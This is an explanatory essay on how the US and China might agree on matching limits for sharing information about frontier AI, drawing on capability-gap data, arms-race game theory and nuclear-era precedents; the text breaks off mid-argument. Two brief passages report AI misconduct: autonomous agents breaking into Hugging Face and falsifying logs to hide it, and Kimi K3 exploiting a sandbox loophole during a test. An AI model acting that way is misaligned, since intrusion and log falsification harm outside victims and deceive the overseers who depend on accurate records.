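# Reciprocal limits on the exchange of AI information between great powers

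## What the United States and China can see of each other's AI

Reciprocal limits on the exchange of AI information are matching restrictions that two rival states agree on so that they can share some information about their most powerful AI systems without revealing everything. The restrictions set what each side discloses, who on the other side receives it and what the receiver may use it for. Governments have a reason to share this information because an AI system that escapes its developer's control, or that a criminal group misuses, can do harm in both countries. They also have a reason to withhold it, since each regards advanced AI as a strategic advantage. The strong claim at issue is that such rivals can manage their shared risks in a checkable way *only* if they first agree on matching limits.

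Today that question is mainly about the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models some months behind. Models from other countries are further behind. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's general index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, calls the two countries "the world's two leading AI powers", and few in Washington would disagree.

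The two governments agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI. (The US government now says "super intelligence" for AI and calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.) After another summit in September, they agreed to establish an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI event, the US broadcaster VOA reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

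Most of the precedents involve the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, which exchanged data on their nuclear forces over several decades while each kept much of its weapons work secret. That record is long enough to test parts of the claim. The United States and China have little comparable history. Their last official AI talks before 2026 took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US delegation consisted of technical experts while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion veered into politics and trade.

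### Models, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers train such a model by running a huge amount of text and other data through a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Training also requires compute, which means the chips and the processing they do. Engineers measure that processing in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

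The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests through an interface it controls, usually for a fee, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that publication is irreversible. A company can monitor a closed model, ban abusive users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where no one can monitor them. An open-weight developer may still keep its training data and methods private.

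Released models also may not show a developer's internal capability, meaning what its unreleased models can do. On April 7, 2026, the US company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. As MacCarthy and Schonander recount, Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests. For those two months, outsiders knew that a more capable model existed because Anthropic had chosen to announce it, but most could not test it.

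### What each side can observe

An American analyst who wants to study Chinese AI can usually download the models. MacCarthy and Schonander describe China's models as almost all open, and say Chinese developers chose openness to embed their models widely at home and abroad. Exceptions include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch lists as available only through an interface, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which launched on July 16, 2026 with the weights to follow by July 27.

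American models are harder for a Chinese analyst to study. US companies publish the weights of some models, but seldom of their best ones. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0.

Published weights allow a good estimate of what went into a model. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active weight and each token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that compute by six times the number of active weights gives about 36 trillion tokens. Outsiders can count the weights in the published file but not the training tokens, so they still rely partly on what the developer chooses to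 report. They have even less information about closed models. Epoch marks its compute estimates for most Chinese open-weight models "likely" or "confident", marks its figure for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) "speculative", and gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Paid access can also hide what a closed American model is able to do, because the public version has its safeguards on. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. An analyst in Beijing, if she can get an account at all, will see refusals, and she cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the skill or has it but won't use it. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting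 the attacks in the test. The two agencies could therefore measure both the Chinese and the American models at near full strength, which a Chinese agency could not do without American help.

That asymmetry applies only to released models. Developers in both countries hide their internal models, most details of their training runs and, where they can, their security failures. According to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index Report, major developers have continued to cut back what they publish about training data and model size, and the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

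Some security failures are more likely to become known than others. VOA describes an incident in which nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI models and taking part in a safety exercise, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to conceal it. That attack had an outside victim, but a failure confined to one laboratory's machines may stay unknown even to that country's government. A government cannot disclose incidents that its companies have not reported to it, and Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents before Washington and Beijing could notify each other. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold most of the knowledge of frontier risks while the state holds the power to act on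 it.

States can also gather information without a rival's help, using satellites, signals intelligence and similar tools, which are known in arms control as national technical means. A satellite can show a large data centre under construction, but not which model is training inside or how well that model behaves.

### How far Chinese models trail

Several organizations have tried to measure the gap between the two countries' released models, or between open-weight and closed models, which is nearly the same comparison. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. The newest measurement of the gap in months comes from an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and covers only cyber skills. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks for AI models, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over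 China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models of 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, general capability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 test | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the released frontier, suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
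| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| The Business Times, on Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best Chinese and US scores on LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

A gap in months is the time since the leading models first reached the trailing model's current score. In AISI's tests, the gap depended heavily on the task. On 70 short cyber exercises, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models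 had gained ground. It warns against inferring anything from these results about skills other than cyber.

The LiveBench figure is harder to interpret than the others. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, and Bloomberg Intelligence put the same gap at about 15 per cent earlier in the year. A percentage difference in test scores does not convert into months, and a test on which all the leading models do well can show little difference between them. Harder tests that summer showed wide gaps. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

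Published figures can therefore support almost any view of the race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) presented the 3 per cent gap as the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months, pointing to US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). That forecast is contestable. A lag of roughly four to eight months in 2026 seems a fair reading of the measurements. The lower end is better supported for general skills in the open-weight comparison, and the upper end rests on CAISI's test of a single Chinese model.

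Comparing released models does not establish how far apart the laboratories' internal models are. If US developers hold a new model for three months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for one, a seven-month gap between released models implies a nine-month gap between internal ones, because the internal gap equals the measured gap plus the US delay minus the Chinese delay. If the two delays were reversed, the internal gap would be five months. Outsiders do not know either delay with any confidence. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes this sort of doubt in Washington, where people who accept that China is behind on benchmarks still ask whether it has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss.

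### Two meanings of "reciprocal restrictions"

The phrase "reciprocal restrictions" can describe two different practices. One is denial, in which each side acts without negotiation to keep technology or information from the other, and the rival responds in kind. Xiao lists examples from 2026. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba barred its staff from using the model. Xiao calls this a pattern of "reciprocal actions" and fears that it could undermine the talks. Export controls on chips are also a form of denial.

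The other practice is to agree on limits so that an exchange can take place. Two governments might agree, for instance, that each will report AI incidents above a certain severity to one named office in the other capital. The report would leave out the model's design, and the receiving office could use it for defence but could not pass it to domestic companies. Each of these restrictions makes it easier for a government to disclose an incident. The claim at issue concerns only agreed limits of this kind, and from here on "reciprocal limits" refers only to them.

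A state can maintain export controls and cooperate on AI safety at the same time. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept off the agenda of the AI talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, as agreeing that even tightening them further would not rule out cooperation on safety.

### The claim in five premises

Stated in full, the claim runs as follows.

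1. Wrong beliefs about a rival's AI raise the danger. A misperception, in this sense, is a false belief about the rival's capability, its intentions or its safety precautions. It might lead a government to cut corners in order to catch up with a lead that does not exist, or to take an accident for an attack.
2. Only credible information corrects such beliefs. A rival's bare assurance will not do if a government with something to hide would give the same assurance. What helps is verification: a process that gives one party grounds, other than the other party's word, to believe that a claim is true or a rule is kept.
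3. Credible information costs security. Evidence good enough to show compliance may also help the rival to copy the system, outpace it or attack it. This is the transparency-security trade-off.
4. Matching limits can make that cost bearable and still leave enough to check. The parties would make a partial exchange, disclosing some agreed kinds of information while the rest stays secret.
5. No other route does the job. Neither spying, nor tests of the rival's published models, nor precautions that each state takes alone would manage the shared risks well enough.

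The word "only" in the claim depends on the premise that there are no other routes. If a government could learn enough by testing published models, or protect itself well enough without learning more, agreed limits might still be useful but would not be necessary. It would be more serious if the fourth premise failed and no information were both safe to hand over and worth checking. The rivals would then face a real danger with no exchange to reduce it.

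MacCarthy and Schonander dispute the need for a bargain. They want the two governments to share testing methods and safety techniques in "parallel", with neither making its disclosures conditional on the other's. That may well work for techniques that each side is glad to see the other adopt. It is less clear that it would work for facts about a government's unreleased models, which that government has reason to withhold and the other would want to check.

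## How wrong beliefs about a rival feed an arms race

The claim's first premise is that misperceiving a rival's AI is itself dangerous. Evidence that corrects an error about the rival's capability may not correct an error about its intentions or its safety precautions.

### Errors about capability, intention and safety

American observers underestimated China's AI capability before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and overestimated it afterward. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, too many of them had believed, against the evidence, that China could not make AI breakthroughs of its own. Policymakers and commentators then called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and overstated DeepSeek's technical advances.

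Qian thinks many Americans are still living in that shock, and she argues against several popular reasons for expecting China to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, although some prominent researchers have returned to China. Chinese assessments also vary. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Eight months later, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap was still narrowing, noting that Kimi K3 had come fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking.

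Chinese reactions to the American debate over slowing AI are an example of misreading a rival's intentions. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety, while Republican leaders in Washington rejected any moratorium. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both camps wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). They were partly right, because Amodei also called for as large a lead over autocracies as possible. But they were probably wrong if they thought the safety concern was a pretext. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said that this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls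 From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

A country can misjudge the precautions that its rival takes. An American who assumes that China ignores AI risk would be wrong. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with models required to be registered and tested. But Americans might also be wrong to assume that Chinese companies are as careful as those rules suggest. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. Only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year, even though monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

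A country can misjudge its own safety too. Mint's *AI race* quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". The same article reports that during a cybersecurity test, Kimi K3 had already exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software.

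In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. A state that does not know how often its rival's systems malfunction has little basis for telling a malfunction from an attack.

### Why states arm: the spiral and deterrence models

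The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Robert Jervis, whose work on it became the standard treatment, defined it in a 1978 article as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. AI fits this definition well. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's software, and the rival cannot tell from outside which use the owner intends. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how one side's reasonable hedging then looks to the other like aggression.

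In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivalries between states turn dangerous. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. Each arms out of fear, the other takes the new arms as proof of hostility, and the growing fear can lead to a war that neither wanted. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and it attacks or makes demands when its opponent looks weak or irresolute. Supporters of the spiral model often cite the years before 1914, and supporters of the deterrence model cite the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

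The two models can have opposite implications for the same disclosure. Suppose that the United States proves to China that it has stopped training its most capable models for six months. If fear drives the Chinese programme, the proof removes a reason to hurry, and China can slow down too. If ambition drives it, Beijing learns that it has six months to catch up. In the essay Qian quotes, Amodei's reasoning is close to the deterrence model: democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Beijing would face the same uncertainty if it proved that China's unreleased models were far behind. The proof might calm Washington, or it might persuade Washington that export controls were working and should be tightened.

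Jervis did not think that either model was always right. A government has to judge which one fits its rival, and that depends on the rival's intentions, which are usually what it knows least about. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues for reassurance, warning that if Beijing came to see US leadership in AI as an existential threat to Communist Party rule at home, it might respond with anything from cutting corners on safety to declaring war. This advice is sound if Beijing acts out of fear, but a deterrence theorist would dispute that it does.

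### A race that neither side wants

A simple game shows how a wrong belief alone can start a race. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. Each cell of the table gives the state's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states like joint restraint best. But a state that restrains while its rival races gets nothing, so the right choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Restraint pays 3 if the rival restrains and 0 if it races, which averages 3(1 − *p*). Racing pays 2 or 1, which averages 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

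3 − 3*p* ≥ 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* ≤ ½.

Now suppose the true chance that the rival will race is 0.3. A state that knows this expects 2.1 from restraint and 1.7 from racing, so it restrains. If it wrongly believes the chance is 0.6, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. The rival would probably have held back, but once it sees the first state racing, it does better by joining, which yields 1 instead of 0. Each state then gets 1, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 3.

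A wrong estimate of the probability that the rival will race changes the state's choice only if the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Estimating 0.45 when the true probability is 0.3 therefore does no harm. But if the state estimates 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6, it restrains itself against a rival that will probably race, and its expected payoff is 1.2 instead of the 1.4 it would get by racing. A deterrence theorist would expect this loss from false reassurance.

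A state can also race when it has judged its rival's wishes correctly. Suppose the American government knows China would rather not race, but believes China expects America to race. America would then expect China to race out of fear, and would have reason to race as well. Better spying by one side would not solve this problem, because each government also has to know what the other has learned. The two states therefore have a reason to exchange information openly even if both have good intelligence services.

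The numbers are illustrative, and the game leaves out a lot, including how much each side spends on safety and the many levels of competition between restraint and an all-out race.

### The missile gap and the German bomb

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype missiles in service sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats attacked President Eisenhower over this "missile gap". Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he would not publish them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting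 about missile production.

American reconnaissance satellites returned their first film in August 1960. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and later accounts put the number ready to fire at about four. Kennedy had already asked Congress that March to speed up the Polaris programme and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, 96 missiles on six Polaris submarines, and 600 heavy bombers. By 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles.

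The false forecast does not fully explain the build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no gap, and the build-up continued after the September estimate. In a 1967 speech he said that the Soviet arsenal had been very small in 1961, but that the Soviets could have enlarged it quickly and the United States had to insure against that. Satellites had corrected the error about Soviet capability within a year or so, but they could not show what the Soviets planned to do. McNamara said in the same speech that with better information about those plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

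The American atomic bomb also began with fear of a rival's lead. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinting at German interest. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. By then the German army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that same month, and Germany kept its work to a modest research programme.

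The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and it cost about $2 billion. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

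Overestimating Germany's chance of building a bomb made the Manhattan Project more urgent, but it would be too strong to say that this error caused the project. Germany was a wartime enemy with some of the world's best physicists, and a cautious government might have built the bomb even if it had thought a German one much less likely. Correcting the error did not stop the project, which by then had other uses. The project also frightened the next rival, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the Soviet response to the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima as one of the two clearest cases of a competitive American programme provoking a counter-programme.

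These cases support a limited version of the premise. Wrong beliefs helped to start or speed up both build-ups, but neither stopped when the facts became known. This suggests that information is most useful before a programme has its own budget and purposes.

### Whether China is racing for human-level AI

The comparable belief today concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. AI far beyond the human level is called superintelligence. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the United States: America should slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can do so only if China does, and China will not, so America cannot. He adds that many people admit they are not experts on China as they make this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold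 Washington an AI race* traces the American fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Chinese policy documents can be read either way. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, presents the evidence through a believer and a sceptic. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The believer translates this as "artificial general intelligence" and takes it as a statement of ambition. The sceptic replies that it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", as a People's Daily article explained a couple of months later. The sceptic adds that a ministry project listed under the term aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips by 2025. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, also says that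 China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes an approach led by applications, in which the state spreads AI through industry and public services without committing all its resources to the most capable model.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on AI risk, mentions a Chinese state-backed programme to develop AGI, whose director, Zhu Songchun, has argued against restraint. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height" of great power competition. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that other members of the policy elite have doubted the technology itself and warned of excessive hype about large language models.

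The spending figures favour the sceptics. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a plan worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, or $28 billion a year across the whole AI industry. ChinaTalk notes that the US Stargate project alone intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba promised about $17.5 billion a year for three years, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that in 2026 four American companies announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year, and describes Chinese firms as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics. Kyle Chan, who wrote that article, has testified to Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and the race to AGI.

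China's low spending may partly reflect US export controls, which restrict what Chinese companies can buy, rather than a lack of interest in AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that, by some estimates, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the giant clusters that American companies build, but scattered them across small and often underused sites. Even so, a government that wanted AGI and expected to lack chips for years might rationally invest in chip factories first.

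Several Chinese companies do say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the ultimate goal. Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu said nobody yet knew how to get there. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger overall, especially on government policy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* took the same view in September 2025, but added that American companies were racing.

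That judgement now looks dated. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, and other Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The same month the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. In December Gao Wen rejected the American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount", but allowed for restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, according to the Free Press Journal.

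There is good evidence that leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but only thin evidence that the Chinese *state* is racing to superintelligence. For an American deciding whether to slow down, the distinction may matter less than it seems, because China could refuse to stop even if it isn't racing. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China has overtaken the United States in AI research citations, patents and the rollout of robots, and suggests that a country in that position is unlikely to slow down readily. Chinese intentions may also change. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth as the country's view of its own relative capability and economic position has changed. An estimate of *p* from early 2025 could therefore be wrong by late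 2026 even if it was right at the time.

### What China believes about American aims

Many Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke traces the suspicion to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that in November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a Chinese institute linked to the intelligence services, accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries.

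Much of this is accurate. The export controls exist, and US officials say openly that they mean to stay ahead. Thorbecke concludes that the difficulty now is persuading Beijing that AI safety is not another name for containment, rather than getting it to take AI risk seriously. American statements alone are unlikely to persuade it while the controls remain.

### Sheehan's argument for mutual visibility

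Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that ignorance makes these suspicions worse. He argues that leaders with no information about the other side's testing and safeguards will "understandably assume the worst" and believe that the rival has given up on safety in a reckless race for the most powerful system. He does not expect the two governments to trust each other, but he expects that American officials who question their Chinese counterparts at length can usually tell whether those counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. He thinks this helps the Americans predict what China will do, though it guarantees nothing.

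Sheehan argues this from how leaders reason and does not document a case in which it happened. The missile gap is a fair precedent, because planners who did not know Soviet intentions prepared for the worst that Soviet factories could produce. Sheehan also wants each country to work on safety for its own sake, whatever the other does. If governments behaved that way, wrong beliefs about a rival's safeguards would do little damage, so his case for dialogue assumes that governments sometimes do not.

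Public benchmarks have not settled the doubts that Qian describes in Washington. She calls these doubts more a psychological problem than a capability one. When she asked how large a lead would be enough to slow down, no one had a clear answer. More information may do little for someone who wants a reason to keep racing. It should help more when the doubt is about something outsiders cannot see, such as a rival's internal models or safety testing.

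### The objection that the conflict is real

Critics can accept everything above and still argue that the race is mainly caused by the two states wanting incompatible things, which each would understand even with perfect information. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that military AI rivalry is more than a security dilemma because each country hopes to use the new technology to change the status quo in its own favour, not merely to defend it.

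This objection can be expressed in the game above, whose conclusion depends on the assumption that racing alone has a payoff of 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If that payoff is *T*, a state restrains only if *p* is at most (3 − *T*)/(4 − *T*). Raising *T* from 2 to 2.5 lowers the limit from one half to one third, so a state that correctly estimates *p* at 0.3 still restrains, but only just. With *T* at 2.9 the limit is about 0.09. When *T* is exactly 3, any doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to start a race. When *T* is higher, a state races even if it is certain that the rival will hold back, so accurate beliefs about the rival do not prevent a race.

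Much of the American debate is therefore about how much the winner would gain. LawAI, a research institute, describes and rejects the argument for racing, which holds that the first country to build smarter-than-human AI will dominate the world, possibly forever, and that the loser will be subjugated or destroyed. Anyone who believes this puts *T* far above 3. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon gives reasons for a lower figure. He argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, or a perfect defence against one, so even a country with a huge lead could not safely invade such a rival. If he is right, some of the apparent conflict rests on an exaggerated belief about the technology, not about the rival, so inspecting the rival's models would not correct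 that belief.

Competition between companies also feeds the arms race, and diplomacy cannot remove it, even if Washington and Beijing come to understand each other perfectly. Thorbecke thinks that the strongest pressure on American developers comes from one another. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, says that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

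The objection is strong against the idea that better information would end the race, but weaker against the more modest claim that wrong beliefs make a race more dangerous. Even states with opposed interests lose if they go to war because one mistook a malfunction for an attack. Karl Mueller, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that even if a disarming first strike with AGI is a fantasy, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead a government to attack first. Credible evidence that the rival was far from that capability could prevent the attack.

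True beliefs can be dangerous as well. AI Prospects argues that a state that believes, "rightly or wrongly", that it is losing might resort to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones, and that some uncertainty about who is winning helps to keep the peace. If the state were in fact losing, an honest disclosure would confirm its fear.

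## When a rival's statement can be believed

The claim's second premise is that only credible information, not a bare assurance, corrects a wrong belief about a rival. Whether this is right depends on how the rival communicates. A government can make a statement that requires no sacrifice, take a step that does require one, show evidence that the other side can check, or offer such evidence only in exchange for something.

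### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

War harms both sides, so two states that could foresee its outcome would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to do so. Part of its answer is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight. They could share it to avoid a war, but they also want a good bargain. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide its strength if revealing it would make a first strike less effective.

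Fearon illustrates this with a simple model. State A decides how much to seize from state B without knowing how bad a war would be for B. Before A decides, B can announce which interests it would fight for. If A seized less after some announcements than after others, B would always make the announcement that led to the smallest seizure, however reluctant it was to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

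In July 1914 this problem made a true warning useless. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they would have expected Russia to say the same thing if it were bluffing. On 18 July the German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

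### What a promise of restraint proves

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise of restraint can be just as uninformative, even when both sides would like to restrain. In the race-or-restrain game, each state does better when the other restrains, whether it restrains too (3 instead of 0) or races (2 instead of 1). A state that has decided to race will therefore promise restraint as readily as one that intends to keep the promise.

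Some economists find this too pessimistic. A state whose promise is believed does best to keep it, because joint restraint leaves it better off than racing alone. But a state that doubts whether its rival believed the promise may race to be safe, and it would have made the same promise even if it had planned to race. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested the argument with experimental games in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* Talking beforehand moved players towards the outcome that was better for both, but the size of the effect depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile in games where each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of its own choice, as Aumann had argued.

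### How a race starts without talk

Two economists have since shown that costless talk can sometimes prevent a race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two states that decide at the same moment whether to arm. A state that holds back gets 0 if its rival also holds back, and loses *d* if its rival arms. Arming costs *c* and brings a gain of *μ* if the rival has not armed. (Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the earlier game gives this one, with *c* = 2, *d* = 3 and *μ* = 1.)

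Each state knows its own *c*, which may be a political or moral cost as well as a financial one, but not its rival's. The two costs are independent of each other. Even the highest possible cost is below *d*, so every state would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. A state with a cost below *μ* is a committed racer, which arms whatever its rival does. Any state that puts the chance of its rival arming at *p* will arm if

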